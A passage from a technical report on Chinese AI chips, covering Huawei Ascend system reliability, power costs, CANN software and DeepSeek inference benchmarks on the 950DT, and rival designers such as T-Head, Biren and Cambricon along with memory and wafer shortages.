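Reports also differ on the date. *华为昇腾超节点已部署1000多套 下一代昇腾960提前亮相* (王, 2026) gives the second quarter of 2027 for an air-cooled 960 system and the third for a liquid-cooled one. 董 gives a date one quarter later for each. The Atlas 960E is fully liquid-cooled, so it should arrive in the second half of 2027.

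### Failures in large systems

The more parts a system has, the more often one of them fails:

> average time between failures = average life of one part ÷ number of parts

If an optical link lasts five years on average, a cluster with 100,000 links has a failure about every 26 minutes. These failures are more disruptive during training because all the chips work on the same job. When one drops out, the others usually have to stop and resume from the last saved state.

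Liao and colleagues estimate the network failures of a system with 8,192 chips:

| | Clos network | UB-Mesh |
|---|---|---|
| Network failures per year | 633 | 89 |
| Time between failures | 13.8 hours | 98.5 hours |
| Availability with 75-minute repairs | 91.6% | 98.8% |
| Availability with 13-minute recovery | 98.5% (calculated here) | 99.8% |

Optical cables and modules cause 574 of the 633 failures in the Clos network, so replacing them with copper helps a lot. Faster recovery helps nearly as much. Huawei's monitoring software is meant to find a fault within 10 minutes and move the job within another three. With the same software, the Clos network would reach 98.5% availability, and the mesh's advantage would shrink from about seven percentage points to little more than one.

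The table also leaves out chip failures. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,000 Nvidia chips, the job stopped 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours, according to 陶. At the same rate per chip, a system with half as many chips would stop about every six hours. Network failures, which occur 98.5 hours apart, would then add little to the total. Huawei has not published its chips' failure rate, which may be higher or lower than Nvidia's.

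UB-Mesh adds a spare chip to each cabinet of 64. If one of the 64 fails, small switches redirect its links to the spare. Messages to the spare take one extra step, which slows training slightly, but the job still runs on 64 chips. Without a spare, the job would have to continue on fewer chips, and software that divides the work evenly over eight or 64 chips would have to divide it differently.

Xu said that Huawei's newer Atlas 950 detects a fault in its optical links and switches to another path within about 100 nanoseconds, without interrupting programs. He also said that redesigned parts make the optics 100 times more reliable, but did not say how Huawei measured this. For the Atlas 960E, Huawei claims 99.8% availability and twice the time between failures. The availability figure matches the paper's estimate after rounding, so it may also cover only the network.

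Large systems are also hard to assemble. Nvidia had difficulty manufacturing even its 72-chip racks, and Epoch AI expects far greater problems in a system with a hundred times as many chips. This could be one reason Huawei started with 1,024 chips.

### Electricity

Huawei can use more power per operation partly because China has plenty of it. Patel and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that since 2011 China had added generating capacity equal to the entire US grid's. They concluded that silicon, rather than electricity, limits Chinese AI. Tom's Hardware reports that power prices in some Chinese regions had fallen to $56 per megawatt-hour by 2025.

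At that price, the electricity to run a CloudMatrix 384 at full power for a year costs about $274,000, roughly $155,000 more than for Nvidia hardware with the same BF16 throughput. Morgan Stanley estimates that each 910C costs Huawei $15,000 to make, which comes to about $5.8 million for the 384 chips. The extra electricity each year costs less than 3% of that amount.

China's electricity supply is not an obstacle at the present scale either. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. If each used as much power as a 910C in a CloudMatrix, including its share of the network and cooling, together they would use about 2.2 GW, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors.

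Individual sites are harder to supply with power. A cluster of 100,000 chips would need about 146 MW at the same rate, and dense systems need liquid cooling, which many older data centres lack. Huawei sells an air-cooled system for those centres, the Atlas 850E, but its domain has at most 96 chips. A customer without liquid cooling therefore loses most of the benefit of a large domain.

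## Software and performance on real models

Faster chips and networks raise the limit on a system's performance, but how close it gets to that limit depends largely on its software. In one extreme case, AMD's MI355X accelerator produced only one or two tokens per second for each user on the day the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026. Within 26 days, AMD's engineers had raised its throughput more than a hundredfold on the same hardware, as Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) measured in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*. Nearly all of the gain came from replacing slow general-purpose routines with code written for the chip.

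### Kernels, compilers and CANN

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on the accelerator, such as a matrix multiplication. A language model runs many kernels for every layer, and a system can lose time inside them, between them and between chips:

| Cause of lost time | Responsible software | Typical remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic units wait for data during an operation | Kernel | Choose better tile sizes and fetch the next tile early |
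| One operation writes its result to memory and the next reads it back | Compiler | Fuse the two into one kernel |
| Chips wait for data from other chips | Communication library | Send data for one group of users while computing for another |
| Chips wait for instructions, or some have more work than others | Scheduler | Prepare the next step early and copy busy experts to several chips |

CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks) is Huawei's software for its AI chips and its counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA. Most developers write their models in a framework such as PyTorch. An adapter passes the model's operations to CANN, whose compiler fuses some of them and plans memory use. CANN's libraries supply ready-made kernels and send data between chips, and its runtime queues the work for the hardware. If no suitable kernel exists, the developer has to write one, usually in Huawei's language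 Ascend C.

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* calls porting "almost friction-free". That can only be true when Huawei already has good kernels for the model's operations. *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and Su, 2026), another Huawei paper, describes the harder case, in which the programmer has to explicitly control the memory levels, the tile shapes and the timing of the Cube and vector cores. Programmers have to repeat much of this work for each new family of models, because it brings new kinds of attention and expert routing.

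SIMT support on the Ascend 950 makes part of porting CUDA code easier, because developers no longer have to rewrite thread-by-thread code as operations on whole rows of numbers. *CANNBot-CAKE* (2026), which describes AI agents that write Ascend kernels, uses SIMT where memory access or control flow depends on the data. Sorting tokens by expert is one such task. SIMT doesn't help with matrix multiplication, which runs on the Cube, and developers program the Cube much as they did on the 910B. The fastest CUDA kernels also contain instructions for Nvidia's own matrix units, so developers still have to rewrite the kernels that matter most.

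Huawei began open-sourcing CANN in August 2025 to attract outside developers. When DeepSeek released V3 and R1, only CUDA could run them well on the first day. CANN could also run V4 well on its first day, and DeepSeek served part of its own traffic on Huawei chips from the start. Shan and colleagues add that DeepSeek designed V4 partly with Ascend in mind, so the V4 launch is better evidence of close cooperation than of CANN's readiness for any new model.

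A recording of V4 running on the 950DT shows how Huawei reduces waiting. The chip computes the shared expert, which handles every token, at the same time as the other experts, so the shared expert adds almost no time. A small general-purpose processor on the accelerator plans how to divide the attention work, which avoids a round trip to the server's main processor. The 950 also has a separate engine for communication, so moving data between chips no longer takes time from the compute cores.

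### DeepSeek-R1 on the CloudMatrix 384

The most detailed inference results for the 910C come from a June 2025 paper by Huawei and SiliconFlow, a Chinese company that hosts AI models. The two companies served DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token. Groups of 16 chips handled prefill, and a group of 160 handled decode. Each chip has two dies, so each of the 320 dies in the decode group could hold one expert. The model ran in INT8 and scored about as well as DeepSeek's own service on 16 benchmarks.

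The paper compares the 910C with DeepSeek's published figures for the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. The last four rows of this table follow from the others:

| | Ascend 910C | Nvidia H800 |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, tokens per second per chip | 6,688 | 4,026 |
| Decode, tokens per second per chip | 1,943 | 1,850 |
| Peak 8-bit throughput | about 1,500 TFLOPS | about 1,980 TFLOPS |
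| Prefill tokens per second per TFLOPS | 4.45 | 2.03 |
| Decode tokens per second per TFLOPS | 1.29 | 0.93 |
| Share of peak used in prefill | 33% | 15% |
| Share of peak used in decode | 10% | 7% |

The shares of peak assume two operations per active weight for each token and leave out attention.

The prefill figures are not directly comparable. The H800 figure is an average over real traffic, excluding text that DeepSeek had already processed and stored. Huawei's figure comes from a controlled test with prompts of exactly 4,096 tokens.

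Huawei emphasises rates per TFLOPS, which favour chips with lower peak compute. In decode, the 910C was only 5% faster per chip but 38% faster per TFLOPS, because its peak is lower. Memory bandwidth is a fairer basis for comparing decode speed, and the two chips have almost the same amount (3.2 TB/s and 3.35 TB/s). Per TB/s, the 910C's lead is about 10%. Dividing by TFLOPS also doesn't account for the 910C's second large compute die or the power it uses.

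The decode rate depends heavily on how long each user may wait for a token:

| Time limit per token | Users per chip | Tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 96 | 1,943 |
| 30 ms | 24 | 974 |
| 15 ms | 8 | 538 |

Cutting the wait to 15 ms reduces throughput by 72%. All three rates depend on the model predicting one extra token in each pass. Huawei assumed that 70% of these predictions were correct, so each pass produced 1.7 tokens on average. With 96 users, predicting the extra token made each pass take about 44% longer, so the net gain in throughput was only 18%.

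Huawei's individual kernels were efficient. Its matrix multiplications reached 77% to 83% of the INT8 peak, and its attention kernel reached 65% of the 16-bit peak, compared with 67% for DeepSeek's kernel on the H800. Prefill as a whole used only about a third of the peak, so much of the loss must have come from outside the matrix multiplications.

Communication was one weak point. When 256 dies exchanged tokens, each sent data to the experts at 54 GB/s and returned the results at 103 GB/s. The network can carry about 200 GB/s per die, so the software used 27% to 52% of its capacity. DeepSeek's software on the H800 reached 39 to 40 GB/s on a 50 GB/s network, or about 80%. Huawei's exchanges still finished sooner because its network is much faster, but according to the paper, its communication software scaled poorly.

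A later Huawei paper, *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025), reports 2,400 tokens per second per chip at 50 ms, with 144 chips and 120 users on each. Throughput depends heavily on text length, so this may not be the 24% improvement it appears to be. The first system had already reached 2,360 tokens per second per chip with prompts of 2,048 tokens and 2,733 with prompts of 1,024.

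There is less evidence from outside Huawei. DeepSeek's research put the 910C at 60% of the H100's inference performance, according to *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference* (Tom's Hardware). The 910C's 16-bit peak is about 79% of the H100's, so by that estimate it also used a smaller share of its peak than the H100 did. SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, publishes a configuration that runs DeepSeek-V3.2 on 32 Ascend cards, so anyone with the hardware can check its figures. With prompts of 128,000 tokens, it takes 26 ms per token when set up for low latency and 107 ms when set up for throughput.

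### DeepSeek's service on the 950DT

On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek released the code it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model on the 950DT, along with data from two hours of operation that afternoon. Requests averaged 98,000 tokens of input. The median user waited 277 ms for the first token and then received about 138 tokens a second, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

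DeepSeek also calculated that, at off-peak prices and 80% load, a 950DT earns 117.9 yuan an hour, compared with 318.1 yuan for an unnamed competing chip. 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元*, infers that the competing chip is Nvidia's B200 or GB200, since DeepSeek's code supports only Nvidia's Blackwell chips and the Ascend 950.

These are the best public figures for any Ascend chip because they come from a commercial service. But *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码，单卡每小时收入118元，国产算力大模型全链条跑通* (大G看科技, 2026) points out that DeepSeek chose the two hours and that the 80% load is an assumption. It also notes that the 950DT is the cheaper choice if its total cost is less than 37.1% of the competitor's. DeepSeek has not published either cost.

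The short wait for the first token is a poor measure of how fast the chip processes a prompt, because DeepSeek had already stored the results for 97.2% of the input, mostly from earlier turns of the same conversations. An average request contained only about 2,700 new tokens. At about 26,000 tokens a second, one chip would process these in roughly 0.1 seconds. It would need nearly four seconds for an entirely new prompt of 98,000 tokens.

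DeepSeek published charts of decode speed at different loads. 钛媒体's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍* reads these values from them. Both systems divided the experts over 64 chips and used the same settings:

| Users per chip | 950DT, tokens/s per chip | B200, tokens/s per chip | 950DT ÷ B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 93% |
| 16 | 4,700 | 5,600 | 84% |
| 32 | 6,800 | 10,500 | 65% |
| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 47% |
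| 128 | 9,150 | 23,800 | 38% |
| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 36% |

With eight users, the 950DT is almost as fast as the B200 despite having half the memory bandwidth. Each pass is so short at this load that fixed delays, such as starting kernels and exchanging small messages, probably take up much of the time on both chips. As the load grows, the B200 can use its extra bandwidth and computing power, and the gap widens.

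A single ratio can therefore be misleading. 中财网's *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026) reports that the 950DT reaches 94% of its competitor's speed for one user at low load, but only 42% of the competitor's decode throughput. Few operators could afford to run expensive chips at such a low load. DeepSeek's 138 tokens a second per user is close to the chart's value for 64 users per chip, which suggests its normal load is near that level.

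In prefill, the 950DT reaches about 37% of the B200's speed in the charts and 33% in DeepSeek's operating data. Its peak FP8 throughput is 18% of the B200's if it has 28 active cores, or 20% if it has 32. The B200 must therefore be using a much smaller share of its peak than the 950DT.

DeepSeek's attention kernels show the same pattern:

| | Ascend 950 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention in prefill | 425 TFLOPS | 1,350 TFLOPS |
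| Share of 16-bit peak | 98.5% | 60% |
| Attention in decode | 372 TFLOPS | 1,024 TFLOPS |
| Share of 16-bit peak | 86.1% | 46% |

The Ascend percentages are DeepSeek's, as reported by 赵. The B200 percentages assume that the kernels calculate in 16 bits, for which the chip's peak is 2,250 TFLOPS. Better software partly explains the Ascend figures, but a slower matrix unit is also easier to keep busy.

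Both Ascend percentages imply a peak of 432 TFLOPS. At the 950's estimated clock of 1.65 GHz, the Cubes would reach 433 TFLOPS on a 32-core chip but only 379 on a 28-core chip. DeepSeek therefore probably tested a 32-core chip, whereas Huawei's eight-chip server appears to use the slower 28-core version.

Communication between chips has also improved. DeepSeek's library for the 950 reaches 90% to 95% of the network's physical limit with 8 to 32 chips. Huawei's 2025 test used a much larger group of 256 dies, so better software may explain only part of the improvement.

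Other companies can't reproduce DeepSeek's results from the released code alone. According to *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950* (Faisal, 2026), the release leaves out the systems that store KV caches, separate prefill from decode, and balance work between copies of the model. The cache system is probably essential to the economics, since 97.2% of the input comes from storage.

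MiniMax, another Chinese laboratory, has published an even more favourable result for its M4 model, which has 2.74 trillion weights and uses 66 billion of them for each token (TechNode, *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support*, 2026). MiniMax says that M4 produces 1,589 tokens per second per chip on the 950DT, the same as rival models on Nvidia's GB300 (Downing, *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals*, 2026). Because the two chips ran different models, the comparison can't separate the quality of the chip from the efficiency of the model. M4 also saves HBM by moving part of its KV cache to solid-state drives, which other models may not do.

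### Training on Ascend chips

Training puts more demands on software than inference does. Most operations need a second kernel to calculate gradients, and thousands of chips have to stay synchronized for weeks. Small numerical errors can build up until the model stops improving.

Huawei has trained large models on its own chips. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes a model with 718 billion weights, 39 billion of them active for each token, which Huawei trained on about 6,000 Ascend chips. It reached a utilisation of 30.0%, and Huawei rates the model as comparable to DeepSeek-R1. Training takes about six operations per active weight for each token. If every chip had a peak of 400 TFLOPS, like the best 910B, the cluster could process 10 trillion tokens in about 38 days:

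> 6 × 39 billion × 10 trillion ÷ (6,000 × 400 TFLOPS × 0.30) ≈ 3.3 million seconds

A cluster of this size is therefore large enough to train a model of R1's class if it runs without long interruptions. But Huawei used simulations to choose model dimensions that suited its chips, so an outside laboratory with its own model design might get lower utilisation.

*Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) reports a further 35% relative gain in utilisation for a smaller model, which would raise it from 30% to about 40%. The gain came from better scheduling and less communication, and the smaller model also needed less memory.

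In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had first tried to train its next model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei engineers on site. DeepSeek then went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference. The account relies on unnamed sources, but it fits later reporting on the wider industry. In June 2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) described Chinese chipmakers as successful in inference but still struggling with training.

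Feng's article was about a partial success. The Shenzhen government says a team led by Huawei used 1,000 Ascend 910Cs to adjust all the weights of DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-weight model (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). This was post-training, which refines an already trained model and usually needs far less data than training one from scratch. It is still a real test of the software, because the chips have to calculate and store gradients for every weight, but it is much weaker evidence of whether a large cluster can run reliably for months.

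DeepSeek now plans to try again. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, reports that the Ascend 950 will be the main hardware for training DeepSeek's next model. 赵 instead cites several sources who expect DeepSeek to use the next generation of Ascend chips. Gerke, in *Huawei Ascend 950DT*, reports plans for a gigawatt-scale cluster of 950DTs. If each chip and its share of the system used as much power as in a CloudMatrix 384, one gigawatt would supply about 690,000 chips. That is more than twice the 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI estimated for 2026, so DeepSeek could not build such a cluster quickly.

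### Whether scarcity improves the software

*The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) argues that export controls have given Huawei and DeepSeek a strong reason to work together. Huawei has no leading laboratory of its own to prove that its chips work, and DeepSeek cannot buy all the computing power it needs. On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released Ascend support for six of its programming tools, including its attention kernels and TileLang, a language for writing kernels. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to run mainly on Huawei's software by 2028, or even 2027.

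DeepSeek's open-source inference code gives other companies a working example of how to serve models on Ascend chips. Developers had tuned most serving software for CUDA, so Ascend users had to spend a lot of time adapting it, according to *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Alibaba as well as Huawei is gaining from the shortage of Nvidia chips, since MiniMax has deployed its M4 model on Alibaba's chips, according to 科创板日报's *MiniMax发布3T级开源旗舰M4 已在国产芯片超节点上推理部署* (2026).

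Chinese companies still buy Nvidia chips when they can, and Nvidia's licensed sales to them reached $2.4 billion in a single quarter. Faisal mentions reports that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving their 2027 Nvidia budgets to domestic chips, but only after new US restrictions. DeepSeek continues to support Blackwell in the code it released for Ascend. The shortage has improved Huawei's software, but there is little sign that these companies would choose Ascend if they had free access to Nvidia's best chips.

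Nvidia's software is also improving. Shan and colleagues found that in about six weeks after V4's release, the B200's output at a fixed speed per user rose from 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens per second per megawatt. Nvidia may also have more room to improve. DeepSeek's attention kernel for prefill reaches only about 60% of the B200's peak, but it already reaches 98.5% of the Ascend 950's, so better code can hardly make it faster there.

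## Other Chinese designers and their routes

Huawei is the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, but many smaller companies compete with it for factories and memory. TMTPost's *华为43%，寒武11%*, a contributor's column from July 2026, counts 15 designers in all. It reports that four of them, Biren, Moore Threads, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, together shipped 258,000 cards in 2025, compared with Huawei's 812,000. The column cites few sources, but its Huawei figure is close to SemiAnalysis's estimate of 805,000.

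| Designer | Background | Recent accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Cambricon | AI chip company listed in Shanghai | Siyuan series |
| T-Head | Alibaba's chip unit | Zhenwu M890 |
| Kunlunxin | Baidu's chip unit | Kunlun series |
| Hygon | Also makes server processors | DCU series |
| Moore Threads | Graphics chip company | S5000 |
| MetaX | Graphics chip company | C600 |
| Biren | Graphics chip company | BR106, BR166 |

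These companies share several of Huawei's methods, especially shorter number formats and large systems of connected chips. Unlike Huawei, the three graphics chip companies design general-purpose GPUs. These work more like Nvidia's chips than the Ascend's Da Vinci cores do, so customers should find it easier to move their programs over from Nvidia's chips.

### Alibaba's Zhenwu chips

T-Head announced three generations of accelerators in 2026, the Zhenwu 810E in January, the M890 in May and the V900 in September:

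| | Ascend 950DT | Zhenwu 810E | Zhenwu M890 | Zhenwu V900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit throughput | 547 TFLOPS | about 200 TFLOPS (estimate) | 600 TFLOPS | Not published |
| Memory | 144 GB | 96 GB | 144 GB | 216 GB |
| Bandwidth to other chips | 2,000 GB/s | 700 GB/s | 800 GB/s | 1,200 GB/s |
| Chips in one system | Up to 8,192 announced, 1,024 shown | – | 128 | Over 1,000 |
| Availability | Late 2026 (planned) | In use | In use | Early 2027 (planned) |

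The M890's throughput figure comes from Peddie's *Alibaba’s T-Head builds China’s Nvidia alternative*. The estimate for the 810E is a third of that figure because Alibaba says the M890 is three times as fast. This estimate is roughly consistent with TechNode's *Alibaba's T-Head unveils self-developed AI chip Zhenwu 810E* (2026), which compares the 810E to Nvidia's H20, a chip with 148 TFLOPS in FP16.

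In 16-bit formats, the M890 is therefore about 10% faster than the best Ascend 950DT. If the M890 had the same throughput per mm² as Huawei's last two generations, it would need about 900 to 1,000 mm² of compute silicon. A single die can't be that large, so the M890 probably has at least two compute dies.

Alibaba also says the V900 is three times as fast as the M890 and calls it the most powerful AI chip in China. But the company has not published a peak speed (Downing, 2026, *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI accelerator*). Tripling the M890's 16-bit speed would give 1,800 TFLOPS. At the Ascend 950's throughput per mm², this would take about 2,650 mm² of compute silicon, roughly what Huawei may need for the Ascend 970 in 2028. The claim more likely refers to a shorter number format or to the speed of complete workloads.

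T-Head redesigned the V900's matrix units for FP8 and FP4, according to *Alibaba says its new Zhenwu V900 is China’s most powerful AI chip* (2026). The chip also supports more scale formats and block sizes for MXFP8 and MXFP4. Smaller blocks or finer scales would reduce the rounding errors that make MXFP4 hard to use on the Ascend 950.

T-Head connects its chips through switches, while Huawei relies mainly on direct links in the Atlas 950. The M890's switch chip carries 25.6 terabits per second, according to Digital Citizen's *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu M890 AI chip with 144GB HBM3*. Divided among 64 chips, that is 50 GB/s each. If every M890 links to each of eight switches, it can send 400 GB/s, or 800 GB/s counting both directions.

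This layout would explain why only 64 chips can communicate at full bandwidth, as Yicai Global's *Alibaba’s T-Head Launches AI Chip With Triple the Computing Performance* reports, although the server holds 128. A slower connection presumably links the two halves of the server.

T-Head promises full bandwidth across more than 1,000 V900 chips. *T-Head unveils Zhenwu V900 AI chip* (Wu, 2026) gives 1,200 GB/s per chip, which is probably 600 GB/s in each direction. An Ascend 950 can send only about 170 GB/s to chips outside its own cabinet, by the earlier estimate from Huawei's UB-Mesh paper. The V900 would therefore suit models that send a lot of data between distant chips, but its network would need many more switches, an expense that Huawei's mesh largely avoids.

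T-Head has an advantage over the independent designers because its parent company, Alibaba, develops the Qwen models and runs China's largest cloud service. Wu reports that M890 systems already serve models with more than two trillion weights, including Qwen3.8 and Kimi K3. Wang (2026) reports in *Alibaba open-sources AI chip software, launches Zhenwu cloud supernode service* that T-Head has also open-sourced its software and rents out large systems through Alibaba's cloud.

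### Biren's optical systems

Biren's first data-centre chip, the BR100 of 2022, had more than 77 billion transistors. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that TSMC made it on a 7 nm process and that it used TSMC's advanced packaging. SMIC's similar N+2 process has an estimated density of about 93 million transistors per mm², at which the BR100's transistors would fill about 830 mm². Finished chips are less dense, so the BR100 would have needed more area and almost certainly had more than one compute die.

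Biren lost access to TSMC in 2023, when the United States put it on the Entity List (*Biren's HK IPO to Tap Redhot Market for AI Chip Stocks*). The company now sells the BR106 and BR166 in volume, according to Biren Technology's *Announcement of Annual Results for the Year Ended December 31, 2025*. Its next series, the BR20X, is due in 2026 and adds separate units for FP8 and FP4. Biren also plans to combine more chiplets in each package.

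Biren has put more emphasis on optical connections than most of its competitors. It has delivered a cluster of 2,048 cards with optical links and optical circuit switches. An ordinary switch turns light into an electrical signal, reads the address on each packet of data and turns the signal back into light. An optical circuit switch redirects the light from one fibre to another. This saves power and time, but each connection stays fixed until the switch changes it, so the method works best when software can determine in advance which chips need to communicate. The switches can also help operators route around a failed card.

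In July 2026 Biren announced a system of up to 1,024 cards with near-packaged optics, according to 证券时报's *壁仞科技推出NPO光互连、分布式解耦架构超节点方案，最大实现1024卡*. Two months later Huawei announced its Atlas 960E, which reports called the first such system in the world. Neither announcement shows which company will deliver one first.

Biren's accounts show how hard it is for a small designer to keep up. In 2025 its revenue tripled to 1.03 billion yuan, but it spent 1.48 billion yuan on research and development. Designing a new chip costs about the same however many the company sells, so Biren needs far more factory capacity to make enough chips to cover its costs.

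### Foreign factories and the competition for supplies

Several of these designers relied on foreign foundries until recently and now need SMIC to replace those foundries. A TMTPost column reports that T-Head has moved its orders from TSMC to SMIC and that Kunlunxin is moving its orders from Samsung. According to the column, Kunlunxin's dependence on Samsung kept it off a government list of secure and reliable AI chips in May 2026.

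The column also estimates how SMIC divides its N+2 wafers:

| Customer | Share | Wafers per month |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 43% | 15,000 |
| Cambricon | 9–11% | 3,000–4,000 |
| T-Head | 5–8% | – |

These figures are rough at best. The wafer numbers imply a total of about 35,000 a month, but the column gives a target of 70,000 for the end of 2026. Huawei's 15,000 would be only 21% of that. The shares may describe average output during the year. The ranking of customers is more credible than the percentages, because Huawei helped SMIC develop the process and also uses it for phone chips.

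TMTPost names national priorities, state shareholders and local governments as the main influences on who gets wafers. Price does not seem to decide it. Hygon benefits because the government wants domestic server processors, while Biren and Moore Threads are among the last to get wafers.

Cambricon's results suggest that supply limits even the second-largest customer in the table. Its revenue rose 108% in the first half of 2026, with a gross margin of nearly 55%, according to Li (2026), in *Cambricon AI chip revenue doubles as China demand surges*. But revenue growth slowed from about 160% in the first quarter to 76% in the second. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmaker Cabricon sees slowing of growth* (2026) attributes the slowdown to supply constraints and stronger domestic competition. Cambricon still made a profit of more than 3.7 billion yuan in the first nine months, according to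 Peddie (2026), in *Cambricon doubles revenue on domestic AI demand*.

Shortages at the larger companies can help the smaller ones. An industry source told TMTPost that ByteDance bought chips from Iluvatar CoreX because Huawei could not deliver and Cambricon had only just resumed supply. Kunlunxin is trying to secure customers in advance. It asked investors in its planned Hong Kong listing to also commit to buying its chips, according to *Baidu's chip unit Kunlunxin is targeting a $50 billion Hong Kong IPO* (Stanciuc, 2026).

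Memory is the other shortage. The capacities of the Zhenwu chips would fit six stacks in every generation:

> 810E: 6 × 16 GB = 96 GB
>
> M890: 6 × 24 GB = 144 GB
>
> V900: 6 × 36 GB = 216 GB

The 810E uses HBM2E, and 16 GB is the size of the stacks that Chinese companies stockpiled in 2024. The M890 uses HBM3. CXMT was making only small amounts of comparable memory in August 2026, so the M890's stacks probably came from abroad. If the V900 has 36 GB stacks, each would most likely need twelve dies, but CXMT's current stacks have eight. T-Head could then face the same problem as Huawei with the 144 GB version of the 950DT.

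T-Head's sales also cast some doubt on Epoch AI's estimate of how the stockpile was divided. Peddie puts shipments at 560,000 units by May 2026, which must include earlier Zhenwu chips because the M890 had only just come out. With six memory stacks each, these chips would have used about 3.4 million stacks. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the 13 million stockpiled stacks, which leaves only 2.6 million for all other Chinese companies combined. T-Head may have bought memory before the stockpiling began, or Huawei's share may have been smaller than Epoch AI assumes. If Huawei's share was smaller, it would have less old memory left for its 910C.

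Domestic memory will not quickly end the shortage, because CXMT's factories also make memory for uses other than accelerators. *Can China's memory chip giant CXMT keep thriving* (Liu, 2026) reports that Tencent and ByteDance are ordering its ordinary server memory. CXMT can sell that memory without HBM's low yields, so it has less reason to move wafers to HBM quickly.

### Memory bonded directly to logic

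In November 2025 Wei Shaojun, a professor at Tsinghua University and a senior figure in China's semiconductor industry association, suggested bonding 18 nm-class DRAM directly to 14 nm-class logic, both of which Chinese factories can already make. The design would need neither SMIC's 7 nm-class wafers nor conventional HBM. Wei said such a chip could match Nvidia's 4 nm chips, according to a translation of his speech in Geopolitechs' *Top Chinese chip expert*.

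The method uses hybrid bonding, as LogicFolding does, but the second layer is memory. Each core can read data from the DRAM directly above or below it. TrendForce calls this near-memory computing because the arithmetic still takes place in the logic layer, but much closer to the data. In Wei's design, software can also reconfigure the logic for different models.

The main benefit is bandwidth. HBM connects through the edge of the logic die, which grows more slowly than its area. Bonded memory connects through the whole face of the die, so its bandwidth can grow as fast as the arithmetic:

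> bandwidth of HBM beside the die ∝ length of the edge ∝ √area
>
> bandwidth of bonded memory ∝ area

A rough example shows the size of the difference. An HBM3E stack takes up about 11 mm of edge and supplies up to 1.2 TB/s, or 0.11 TB/s per mm. Suppose that memory occupies two sides of a square die. For the bonded version, suppose that the copper pads are 10 µm apart, that a tenth of them carry data and that each of these carries 1 Gb/s, about a tenth of the speed of an HBM3E line. That makes 0.125 TB/s per mm² of die:

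| Die area | Relative arithmetic speed | HBM3E on two sides | Bonded memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 mm² | 1 | 3.1 TB/s | 25 TB/s |
| 400 mm² | 2 | 4.4 TB/s | 50 TB/s |
| 800 mm² | 4 | 6.2 TB/s | 100 TB/s |

The last column is what the connections could carry. The DRAM itself may not be able to supply data that fast.

Even a fraction of this bandwidth would help with decode. 3DTested's *China claims domestically-designed 14nm logic chips can rival 4nm Nvidia silicon* puts Wei's design at 120 TFLOPS. If that is an FP16 figure, it is about an eighth of the H100's. Wei's comparison with Nvidia can therefore hold only for work that depends on memory bandwidth, or for performance per watt or per yuan. With 20 TB/s of bandwidth, the chip would need 6 operations per byte to use its arithmetic units fully, compared with about 260 for the 950DT in FP8. It could reach full speed with about three users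 in each pass, while the 950DT needs about 130. In prefill, it would be far slower than the H100 or the 950DT.

### Energy, capacity and heat

Moving a bit over a few micrometres takes much less energy than sending it across an interposer. Wei says that a computing centre with his chips would use 85% less energy than one with a traditional design and cost 57% as much. He does not specify the traditional design, and shorter memory connections alone could hardly save that much against a modern Nvidia chip. HBM takes very roughly 4 pJ to deliver a bit, so at full bandwidth the H100 spends about 107 W on it:

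> 3.35 TB/s × 8 bits × 4 pJ ≈ 107 W

That is about 15% of the chip's 700 W limit. The share is higher in decode, when many arithmetic units are idle, but probably still far below 85%. The older 14 nm transistors would also use more energy per operation, which would offset part of the saving.

Capacity is a harder limit. One die in a twelve-die HBM3E stack holds 3 GB on roughly 120 mm². At that density, a single layer of DRAM over an 800 mm² logic die would hold about 20 GB, and 18 nm-class DRAM would hold less. DeepSeek-R1 takes about 671 GB in an 8-bit format, so its weights alone would fill at least 34 such chips. Designers could add more layers of DRAM, but these would need TSVs, as HBM does. They could also keep most of the model in slower memory outside the package, but the chip would lose much of its bandwidth advantage whenever it read from there.

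Heat limits the design too. DRAM stores each bit as a small electric charge, which leaks faster at high temperatures. Above about 85 °C, the memory usually has to refresh its data twice as often, which uses energy and leaves less time for reads. Logic dies in accelerators often run hotter than that, so a logic die with DRAM bonded to it would have to use less power or have better cooling.

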